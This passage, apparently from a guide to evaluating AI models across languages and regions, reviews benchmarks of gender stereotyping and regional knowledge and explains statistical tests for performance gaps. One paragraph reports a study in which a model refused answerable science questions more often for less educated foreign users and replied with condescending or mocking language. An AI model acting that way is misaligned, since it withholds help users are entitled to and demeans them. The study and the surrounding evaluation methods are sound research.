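The shift towards men was large in Hindi and Yoruba, smaller in Swahili, and not statistically clear in Hausa. Since Yoruba and Hausa are both Nigerian languages, the country alone can't explain the difference. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that models copy the films and television in their training data, where about three in four characters are men. In English, the shift was also unclear for the Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian prompts, so an English-only test would have missed most of the problem. Oddly, the media figure is exactly 51.3% for all four nationalities in English. The team may have pooled them, in which case the table shows little about how nationality affects English scripts.

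A figure of 51.3% looks balanced, but an average over roles can hide strong stereotypes. Kazemi and colleagues score each role from −2, if the character is always a man, to +2, if always a woman. Pooled over all models and languages, the generated media scored +0.51 for secretaries, +0.48 for hairdressers, −0.33 for doctors and −0.66 for legislators. The average of these four is

$$\frac{0.51+0.48-0.33-0.66}{4} = 0.$$

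An evaluator who reported only this signed average would find no gap, even though the secretaries and hairdressers are mostly women and the doctors and legislators mostly men. Ignoring the signs gives an average of about 0.5, which at least shows that the roles are unbalanced. Reporting each role next to its reference figure is better still, because a script in which half the legislators are women would be inaccurate for most countries.

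Accuracy and balance can conflict. When Kazemi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for balanced representation, the correlation between its characters and the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. The model overcorrected, putting women in roles that people associate with men. Asking it to match each country's real demographics avoided this but didn't reliably improve accuracy. An evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the aim is to reflect society as it is or to show women and men equally often.

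Models can also stereotype the person they are writing to. For *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write persuasive messages, such as one asking a "female coworker" or a "male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. GPT-4o compared each pair of messages on 19 features of style, such as politeness and directness, and scored each difference from −3 to 3. Messages to women were warmer and more polite, and messages to men were more direct and more focused on achievement. Human readers noticed the same pattern in messages from Llama 3.3.

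To get one number per model, Pauli and colleagues averaged the signed differences for each of the 19 features, then added up the absolute values of those averages. Extra warmth towards women therefore can't cancel out extra directness towards men. But differences can still cancel within a feature, for example if a model is warmer to sisters than to brothers and colder to female bosses than to male ones. The total will also be above zero even for a model that treats everyone alike, because random differences add up when their signs are removed.

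The team tested 16 languages with one model, GPT-5-mini. The stereotypes were similar in all of them, though the overall difference was significantly larger in Chinese than in any other language except English. The size of the difference was not related to gender inequality in the countries where people speak each language. All the prompts were in English, and only the language of the reply changed. People who write their requests in another language may get different results, as Kazemi and colleagues found with Hindi and Yoruba.

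## Measuring performance by region

Two people can ask the same question in the same language and need different answers. If someone asks a chatbot in Spanish how old they must be to vote, the right answer is 18 in Spain and 16 in Argentina. A model that always answers 18 misinforms Argentine users, even if it understands Spanish perfectly. An evaluator who records only the language would miss this error if the questions came from Spain, and might mistake it for poor Spanish if they came from Argentina.

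A model's performance can vary with the region a question is about or the region the user comes from. For example, a model might answer questions about Ghanaian law poorly no matter who asks, or it might explain chemistry less well to a user who says they live in Ghana. Evaluators can look for the first problem by asking about many places. To find the second, they need to compare the model's answers to the same questions from users in different places.

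### Photographs and statistics

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six image-recognition systems on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each system suggested five labels per photograph, and human judges decided whether any was right. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for items in the United States than for items in Somalia or Burkina Faso. Accuracy was about 10% lower in homes with a monthly income under $50 than in homes with more than $3,500.

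The systems often mislabelled things that look different in different places. All six labelled a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home as food. For soap in a British home, they suggested sinks, bathroom accessories and a soap dispenser. DeVries and colleagues trace such errors partly to the photographs that developers train on, few of which come from Africa, India, China or South-East Asia. Developers also tended to search for photographs in English, and a search for "wedding" in English returns different pictures from the same search in Hindi.

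Income and region are hard to separate because the poorest homes are mostly in poor countries. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found that kitchen sinks in poor and rich homes differ in shape, angle and background. A performance gap between countries may therefore partly reflect household income, so an evaluator who knows that income should report results by both country and income.

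Language models have similar gaps in what they know. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, about some 200 countries. If a model answers $a$ and the true figure is $b$, its error is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A model that estimates unemployment at 8% when it is 5% has an error of 3/8, or 0.375. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. The average error was higher for low-income countries (0.480) than for high-income ones (0.346). Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions.

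This measure makes a given error count for more when the true value is small. An error of 0.1 tonnes in carbon dioxide emissions per person is large for a country that emits 0.2 tonnes and trivial for one that emits 15. Emissions were among the statistics with the largest gaps, so the formula may explain some of the difference between rich and poor countries, though probably not all of it.

Web access can narrow the gap between income groups. When Moayeri and colleagues let a Cohere model search the web, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between its best and worst income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The comparison covers only one model, but it is a good reason to test a chatbot with search switched on if people will use it that way.

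More recent tests still find regional gaps. *TiEBe* (2025) found gaps in models' recall of notable events, and *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model it studied checked claims from the Global North more accurately than claims from the Global South. In *ListQA* (2026), models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content. Because 78% of the test's questions are about North America, the overall score mostly reflects how well models know that region.

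### Countries that share a language

For *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), native speakers wrote 500 questions about everyday life, such as what snack preschool children commonly eat. The team then asked people in 16 countries and regions the same questions, normally five people in each. A model's short answer counted as correct if it matched an answer from any of the five. The models' average accuracy was 79% for the United States, 51% for Iran, 21% for northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia.

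Those figures mix regional knowledge with language ability, because the models answered the American questions in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic. A fairer test of regional knowledge compares places that share a language. GPT-4 scored 31.6 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, but the gap between Spain and Mexico was only 4.4 points. The Korean comparison doesn't hold language completely constant, though. Human reviewers read a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers and found that 18% of those about North Korea used words that only South Koreans use.

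Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended the test to more countries and published scores for a newer model, GPT-4.1. The table shows three Arabic-speaking countries:

| Questions about | Asked in Arabic | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 61.4% | 54.4% |
| Morocco | 31.2% | 43.4% |

An average score for Arabic would hide GPT-4.1's poor performance on Morocco. The gap between Egypt and Morocco is 33 points when the questions are in Arabic and 15 when they are in English, so more than half of it seems to depend on language. Moroccan Arabic differs considerably from the standard written form, and the scoring required an exact match after adjusting for spelling and word endings. A sensible answer in standard Arabic could therefore be marked wrong if the Moroccan participants used a local word. GPT-4.1 also showed a large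 gap in Tamil, scoring 65.2% on Singapore and 38.6% on Sri Lanka.

All these countries were new to the benchmark. Ousidhoum and colleagues focus on them because developers may have trained models on the original questions, which have been public since 2024.

A "correct" answer in BLEnD may not be typical of the whole country, because so few people answered for each country and sometimes they all came from one area. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) raises another problem, which is that BLEnD's questions name the country, while people in Spain don't add "in Spain" when they ask a chatbot about dinner. A model that knows the Spanish answer could still give the Mexican one to a user in Madrid, and BLEnD would not detect it.

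### Four kinds of regional knowledge

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to separate language from regional knowledge. The team collected more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, covering 127 language-country combinations. Most of the questions come from school, university, professional and licensing exams. This is a native benchmark, but each question also has an English translation by GPT-5.5, so the team could ask a model the same question in both languages.

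GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four kinds. The examples below are invented. The scores are averages over the four commercial models in the study: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Kind of question | Example | In-language accuracy | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic: the answer is the same everywhere | Which organ produces insulin? | 77.2% | 75.2% |
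| Region-conditional: the answer depends on the country | At what age can citizens vote? | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Region-anchored: a widely documented fact about a place | What is the capital of Ghana? | 83.8% | 81.7% |
| Region-embedded: a fact recorded mainly in local sources | Which drum leads a particular village dance? | 69.3% | 60.8% |

In the original languages, the commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, and the open-weight models scored 14.4 points lower. A developer who tests a model only on capitals, wars and presidents will therefore overestimate how well it answers questions about a country in general.

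The size of the drop depends on how GPT-5.5 distinguished the two kinds. It labelled a fact as region-embedded if English reference works seemed unlikely to cover it. That makes some drop almost inevitable for models trained mostly on English text, and GPT-5.5 may also have been more likely to apply this label to facts it couldn't recall itself. Two human experts checked 100 of the labels. They agreed with GPT-5.5 on 79.5% on average, and with each other on 76%. The labels are thus about as consistent as human ones, but questions near the boundary could easily belong to the other kind.

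The prompt also told the models which country each question came from, which helped them somewhat on region-conditional questions. A chatbot user in Buenos Aires may not indicate their country, so the 73.7% figure doesn't measure how often a model would assume the wrong country in an ordinary conversation.

### Is it the language or the knowledge?

Each question is asked in two languages, so there are four possible outcomes. The next table shows them for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, and Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It excludes region-agnostic questions. Romanou and colleagues published the two middle rows and each model's total accuracy, from which the other rows can be calculated by subtraction.

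| Outcome | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 65.3% | 19.9% |
| Right only in the original language | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Right only in English | 3.8% | 24.0% |
| Wrong in both | 17.3% | 43.1% |

If a model answers a question correctly only in English, it has the knowledge but can't use it in the original language. If it is wrong in both, it probably lacks the knowledge. Most of Gemini's errors in the original languages are on questions it also gets wrong in English, so improving its Hausa or Bengali alone wouldn't fix them. Llama could gain a lot from better language skills. Some of these outcomes are luck. A model that picked every answer at random would be right only in English 19% of the time, and right only in the original language just as often.

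All four commercial models did better on these questions in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, while 18 of 20 open-weight models did better in English. The commercial models may recall a local fact more easily in the language they learned it in. But translation could produce the same pattern. Nobody checked all the English versions, and the benchmark's largest subject, with 28,000 items, is language and linguistics, where a question about Yoruba spelling, for example, may make no sense in English. Three of the four commercial models also did better in the original language on region-agnostic questions, where local knowledge shouldn't matter, so translation probably explains at least part of the difference.

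Romanou and colleagues then looked more closely at knowledge that models have only in English. They took the questions that a model got right in English and found the share that it got wrong in the original language. Call this share $D_{\text{spec}}$ for questions that involve a region and $D_{\text{agn}}$ for region-agnostic ones. The difference-in-differences measure is

$$\Delta = D_{\text{spec}} - D_{\text{agn}}.$$

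The idea is that difficulty with reading Hausa should affect a question about insulin as much as one about Nigerian history. Subtracting $D_{\text{agn}}$ removes that general difficulty, and whatever remains is regional knowledge that the model can use only in English. For Gemini 3.5 Flash,

$$\Delta = 9.3\% - 10.5\% = -1.2 \text{ points},$$

so regional knowledge was no harder for it to carry over than any other kind. (The 9.3% is an average of the shares for each language, which is why the earlier table doesn't reproduce it.) The highest value was 5.8 points, for Qwen 3-32B, whose two shares were 32.7% and 26.9%. In every model, then, general difficulty with the language accounted for most of the loss.

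The measure is also sensitive to guessing. Suppose a model knows exactly the same facts in both languages: 60% of the answers to region-agnostic questions and 40% of the answers to the others. It guesses the rest at random, separately in each language. An answer that was a lucky guess in English will be wrong in the original language three times out of four, so

$$D_{\text{agn}} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.25} \approx 10.7\%,$$

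$$D_{\text{spec}} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.25} \approx 20.5\%.$$

That gives a $\Delta$ of almost 10 points for a model with no language problem. Real models don't guess so randomly, so the effect is likely smaller in practice. But $\Delta$ was positive for 16 of the 20 open-weight models, and guessing alone might explain that.

### The best model overall may not be the best locally

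Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest macro-average across the 91 languages. Another model scored higher in 36 of them, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8. In Kannada, for example, GPT-5.5 led by 78.4% to 78.2%, a difference of one question out of 541. In Oromo, the small Gemma 3-4B came first with 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the ranking there means little.

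The overall ranking is still useful, because its median rank correlation with the rankings for individual languages was 0.95. A buyer who needs a model for Idoma, where GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 47.0% to 42.7%, could use the overall ranking to pick three or four candidates and then test those in Idoma.

Some questions defeated nearly everyone. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if their 23 models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. This was true of 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, but the share varied widely by country:

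| Country | Questions | Knowledge-dark |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% |

Qatar, Israel and Hungary also had high shares, but each had fewer than 260 questions.

Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing countries by their exam results, because each country's exams have their own subjects and level of difficulty, so the results don't establish that models know least about Ghana. Most of the 23 models are also open-weight, and the best commercial models may know some of the answers that these models missed. Failure in English shows missing knowledge only if the translation is sound, and that is doubtful for languages such as Tyap and Jju, which GPT-5.5 may hardly know.

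Some answer keys may also be wrong. On about half of Ghana's knowledge-dark questions, the models did significantly worse than guessing, which means they tended to choose the same few options marked wrong. This could be because the models share an error or because the key is wrong. The Galician results look similarly suspicious, because no model scored above 31.7% even though Galician closely resembles Portuguese and Spanish. Local experts could check the answer keys by answering a sample of these questions.

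The benefit of asking in the original language also varied between countries that share it. Averaged over the models, asking in Spanish instead of English raised accuracy by 0.2 points across 16 Spanish-speaking countries and territories, but accuracy rose by 2.3 points for Costa Rica and fell by 4.4 for Panama. The Spanish average fell outside the 95% intervals of five of the 16, and chance alone would produce about one such case, so the variation is probably real, although Panama's figure is based on only 40 questions. The difference was clearer for Chinese. Asking in Chinese raised accuracy by 3.6 points on questions from mainland China and lowered it by 1.2 on those from Hong Kong.

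These differences show how much the choice of language matters for each country's exam. They don't show which country a model answers questions about most accurately, because a model could do badly on questions about Costa Rica in both languages. Comparing countries directly requires asking the same questions about each one, as in BLEnD.

### When the user comes from another country

Models may also give worse answers to people from some countries, even when the question has nothing to do with geography. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They inserted a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's country, education and command of English.

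One experiment used biographies with very similar wording and identical hobbies, so that little changed except education and country. These were the scores on the science questions:

| User in the biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
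| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude scored almost the same for educated users from either country, but 22 points lower for less educated Iranians than for less educated Americans. A test that used only educated Iranians would have missed this gap, and one that averaged the two education levels would have shown a gap about half as large. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama scored much lower when given any user biography, and its scores were nearly as low for educated Americans as for less educated Iranians, so the drop may have more to do with the extra text than with the user.

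All three models were also significantly less accurate on the questions about misconceptions when the user's biography was in imperfect English, even though the questions were the same. Accuracy dropped most for users who also had little education.

Part of Claude's problem was that it refused to answer questions it could answer. It declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. For example, it refused to tell a Russian villager which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when it knew nothing about the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users. Some replies imitated broken English.

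The biographies exaggerate what a model would usually know about someone. The less educated users are close to caricatures, such as a man from a small Russian village who fishes and repairs old cars. Few people introduce themselves like that before asking a science question. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations can gather similar details gradually, so the situation isn't wholly artificial.

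GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other two models from 2024. The three differed so much that their results can't be assumed to hold for any current model. The experiment is easy to repeat. An evaluator could write several biographies for each country, so that no single hobby or turn of phrase determines the result, and include a version that just states the country. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would show whether the model can't answer correctly or refuses to.

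## Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation's questions as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones, so a different sample would produce a slightly different gap. Statistical tests assess whether chance in the selection of questions could explain a gap. They can't detect a bad translation or a lenient judge, which distort the score no matter how many questions there are.

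### Standard errors and the z-test

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a score $s$ on $n$ independent right-or-wrong items,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}},$$

and the 95% confidence interval is $s \pm 1.96 \times SE$. If two groups have separate items, the gap between them has the standard error

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}.$$

The interval for the gap is $(s_1 - s_2) \pm 1.96 \times SE_{\text{gap}}$. The two-proportion z-test divides the gap by its standard error, $z = (s_1-s_2)/SE_{\text{gap}}$, and the gap is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. (Textbooks often calculate the standard error from the two groups' combined score, which makes little difference when the scores are close.)

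These formulas are unreliable on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a slightly more complicated formula that most statistics packages include, runs from 84% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that in simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which did well at every size they tried.

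Fisher's exact test compares results from two small groups of separate test items. Suppose a model gets 20 of 20 English questions right and 15 of 20 Hausa ones. If the five errors fell at random among the 40 answers, all five would be in the same language 4.7% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model were equally accurate in both languages. The z-test gives 1.0%, which overstates the evidence from so few items. Fisher's test tends to understate the evidence and miss real gaps, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval for the difference.

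### One data set, two answers

Suppose a model answers 500 parallel items in English and Swahili:

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 385 | 40 | 425 (85%) |
| Wrong in English | 20 | 55 | 75 |
| Total | 405 (81%) | 95 | 500 |

The z-test uses only the totals:

$$z = \frac{0.85-0.81}{\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500}+\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{500}}} \approx \frac{0.04}{0.0237} \approx 1.7.$$

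The p-value is 0.09, and the interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 8.6 points, so the gap isn't significant.

McNemar's test is a paired test, which compares the languages item by item. It uses only the items with different results, here the $b = 40$ that the model got right only in English and the $c = 20$ it got right only in Swahili:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 2.6.$$

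Now the p-value is 0.01, the interval runs from 1.0 to 7.0 points, and the same four-point gap is significant.

The two tests disagree because they expect different amounts of noise. If the languages were equally hard for the model, each of the 60 items would be like a coin toss between English and Swahili, and 60 tosses rarely split 40 to 20. The z-test treats the English and Swahili results as unrelated. In that case about 142 of the 500 items would have different results, and a lead of 20 among 142 is unremarkable ($20/\sqrt{142} \approx 1.7$). In reality, a question that is hard in English is usually hard in Swahili too. The correlation between the two sets of results is $r = 0.58$, and pairing subtracts the variation they share:

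$$SE_{\text{paired}}^2 = SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1SE_2.$$

Miller calls this a "free" reduction in error. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit in 40 comparisons between models that had answered the same questions. The unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. The same arithmetic applies to one model tested in two languages. Anyone with a parallel benchmark should therefore keep the results for each item, because the totals aren't enough for a paired test.

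When few items have different results, an exact version of McNemar's test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 such items. In the Swahili example, it gives a p-value of 0.013 instead of 0.010. Kotawala found two models 0.46 points apart for which the standard version gave 0.049 and the exact one 0.054. These values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but the difference between them is too small to justify opposite conclusions about the gap.

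### Which test suits which design

| Design | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Separate items for each group, large samples | Two-proportion z-test |
| Separate items for each group, small samples | Fisher's exact test or a Bayesian interval |
| Same items, right-or-wrong answers | McNemar's test |
| Same items, graded answers | Permutation test or paired bootstrap |
| Several items from one passage, template or speaker | Clustered standard errors |
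| Several answers to each item | Average the answers to each item first |
| Many languages ranked by several models | Friedman test, then Dunn tests |
| An uneven mix of languages, tasks and models | Mixed-effects model |
| One suspicious item | Differential item functioning |

A permutation test estimates what the results would look like if the group labels were unrelated to the scores. For paired scores, the evaluator takes the difference on each item, then over many rounds flips the signs at random and recalculates the average. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the shuffled average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Kumar used 20,000 rounds to test changes in stereotype scores between languages.

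The bootstrap gives an interval instead. The evaluator draws 500 items at random from the original 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times, calculates the gap each time, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. For parallel items, each draw must take the English and Swahili answers together. The bootstrap is useful for metrics that aren't simple averages, but Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are also too narrow on small tests.

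### Related items and repeated runs

All these methods assume that the units they count are independent. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 items, but they are 250 questions in ten languages. If a question is hard, it is probably hard in all ten, so the test contains less information than 2,500 separate questions would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for items from the same cluster:

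$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \neq j}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s}).$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ and $s_{j,c}$ are the scores on two different items in cluster $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. When items in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On MGSM, the error was 1.88 times the ordinary standard error. *M-GATE* (2026), another multilingual benchmark, did not correct for this clustering in one check that pooled languages, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification. Pairing parallel items in an English–Swahili comparison accounts for the shared questions, but an average over several languages needs the correction.

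Recordings of the same person can also form a cluster. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the speech-recognition data of Koenecke and colleagues, using 4,282 snippets from only 105 speakers. When they treated every snippet as independent, particular combinations of race and gender had significant effects beyond the separate effects of race and gender. After they averaged each speaker's snippets, race and gender still mattered, but the combinations no longer had a detectable extra effect.

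Clusters can make a large test surprisingly imprecise. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared two ways to choose 100 mathematics problems. With 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score between random draws was 2.7 points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2. The standard formula for the loss is the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

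where $m$ is the number of items per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 7.7, so the 100 problems were worth about 13 independent ones.

Clustered methods need a fair number of clusters. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a set of ten, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. On a programming test whose tasks all came from one software project, the equivalent intervals never contained it. A Hausa benchmark of 300 questions from three exam papers would have the same problem, because three papers are too few to show how much exam papers vary. Qiu's solution is to estimate $\rho$ from earlier results that cover more sources.

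A model's answers also vary from run to run. Asking each question several times reduces this noise, but the answers to one question form a cluster, so they should be averaged before testing rather than counted as extra items. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many answers are collected, because the variation between questions remains. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the differences between questions.

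### Many languages, mixed data and single items

Fifty languages make 1,225 pairs, so it helps to start with one test of whether languages differ at all. The Friedman test ranks the languages separately for each model and checks whether the rankings agree more than expected by chance. Suppose English ranks first, French second and Hausa third for all four models tested. Three languages have six possible orders, so four random rankings would all match with probability $(1/6)^3$, or about 0.5%. Dunn tests then compare particular pairs or groups, as *DEPART* did with its resource tiers. Ranks ignore the size of a gap, so Hausa would be third whether it trailed French by 1 point or 30.

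Both *DEPART* and Hu and colleagues used mixed-effects models to separate the effects of language, task and model. This method assumes, among other things, that the variation left unexplained is equally large in every language and follows a bell curve. Hu and colleagues found that their data violated both assumptions. Their rankings hardly changed when they removed outliers, so the rankings are probably reliable, but Hu and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to other data.

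Differential item functioning is a method for finding single items that are unusually hard in one language. It comes from educational testing, where researchers compare people of equal overall ability. An evaluator with results from many models can likewise compare models with similar overall scores. For example, suppose 30 models score between 75% and 85% overall in English, and 30 do so in Spanish. If 27 of the first set answer the accounting question about stock turnover correctly but only 9 of the second do, the translation is worth checking. The method can't detect a translation that makes every item slightly harder, since that lowers the overall scores used for matching. Models trained on similar data also tend to make the same mistakes, so results from 30 models are weaker evidence than results from 30 people.

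### How many items a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size. For separate groups, 80% power at the 5% significance level requires roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[s_1(1-s_1)+s_2(1-s_2)]}{(s_1-s_2)^2}$$

items per group. Detecting 85% against 83% therefore takes about

$$\frac{7.85 \times (0.1275+0.1411)}{0.02^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

items in each. For parallel items, the bracket in the formula becomes $d-(s_1-s_2)^2$, where $d$ is the share of items with different results in the two languages. The last column assumes 12%, as in the Swahili example.

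| True scores | Independent items per group | Parallel items |
|---|---|---|
| 85% and 75% | 250 | 90 |
| 85% and 80% | 900 | 370 |
| 85% and 83% | 5,300 | 2,300 |
| 85% and 84% | 20,600 | 9,400 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many items. With 250 parallel questions, as in MGSM, and the same 12%, an evaluator has 80% power only for gaps of about 6 points or more. The evaluator can estimate the share $d$ from a pilot or from an earlier model's results. Calculating the paired figure directly is best, because Kotawala found that a common shortcut for adapting the output of unpaired calculators gives only half the number of items needed.

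Collecting more answers to each question can help when new questions are expensive. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduced the smallest gap detectable with 80% power from about 13 points to 7.5.

Small tests also tend to overestimate the gaps they detect. If the true gap is 2 points and only gaps above 6 reach significance, every significant result will overstate the true gap at least threefold. Kumar estimated that resolving the smaller shifts in stereotype scores would take about 850 items per language, and warns that the reported drops are probably overestimates for this reason.

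### Testing 50 languages

If a model is equally good in English and 50 other languages, comparing each of the 50 with English at the 5% level will still produce 2.5 statistically significant gaps on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it declares significant. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in position $i$ a limit of $0.05 \times i/m$. Here are both for eight invented comparisons with English:

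| Language | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| Yoruba | 0.004 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 |
| Swahili | 0.010 | 0.00625 | 0.01875 |
| Amharic | 0.028 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 |
| Bengali | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 |
| Hindi | 0.042 | 0.00625 | 0.03750 |
| French | 0.200 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 |
| Spanish | 0.620 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 |

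Six gaps are significant without a correction. With the Bonferroni correction, only the gaps for Hausa and Yoruba remain significant. For Benjamini-Hochberg, the evaluator finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, which is Bengali's, and keeps that gap and all those above it. This keeps five gaps, including the one for Amharic, even though Amharic's p-value is slightly over its limit.

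Benjamini-Hochberg suits a developer who wants a list of languages to investigate, because one false lead among twenty does little harm. Bonferroni is better if each finding could lead to a public accusation or a cancelled launch. However, with 50 comparisons, keeping 80% power under Bonferroni takes about 2.2 times as many items, which raises the 5,300 per group to roughly 11,500. The evaluator also has to decide which comparisons count before seeing the results. Testing 50 languages and then correcting only for the eight that looked interesting does not properly control false positives, because those eight were chosen from all 50 results.

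### A non-significant gap is not parity

Suppose a model gets 85% of 200 English questions right and 80% of 200 different Hausa questions. The 5-point gap isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the data are as consistent with a serious gap as with no gap. The result therefore doesn't show that the model works equally well in both languages. Smaller tests are less likely to detect a real gap, so a developer who treated a nonsignificant gap as parity could claim parity by running a smaller test.

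To support a claim of parity, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the gap is too large and requires evidence that it isn't. The evaluator first sets a margin $m$, the largest acceptable gap. Two one-sided tests then check that the gap is below $+m$ and above $-m$. At the 5% level, this means checking that the gap's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

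In the Swahili example, the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points:

| Margin | Is the interval inside it? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | No | Parity not established |
| ±10 points | Yes | Equivalent within 10 points |

With the wider margin, the gap is both significantly different from zero and small enough for the groups to count as equivalent. Both results can hold because one test checks whether the gap differs from zero, while the other checks whether it is smaller than the margin.

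*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of 12 models on English and Korean versions of eight kinds of logic puzzle. The gaps (English minus Korean) ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, within the ±10-point margin the team had set in advance, and they concluded that accuracy was equivalent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest gap, scoring 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean. With 2,400 puzzles in each language, that gap has a z-score of about 3.5, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. Whether it is acceptable depends on the margin, and ten points seems wide for a claim of equal performance.

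A margin therefore needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale because this was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. It also reported results for margins of 5 and 7. These reasons are sensible for judging whether a difference is noticeable, but the margin for the health assistant in Nigeria and Niger should depend on how many more missed emergencies the company and its doctors would tolerate in Hausa.

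Equivalence tests need many items too. If the true gap is zero and a share $d$ of parallel items have different results, 80% power requires

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,d}{m^2}.$$

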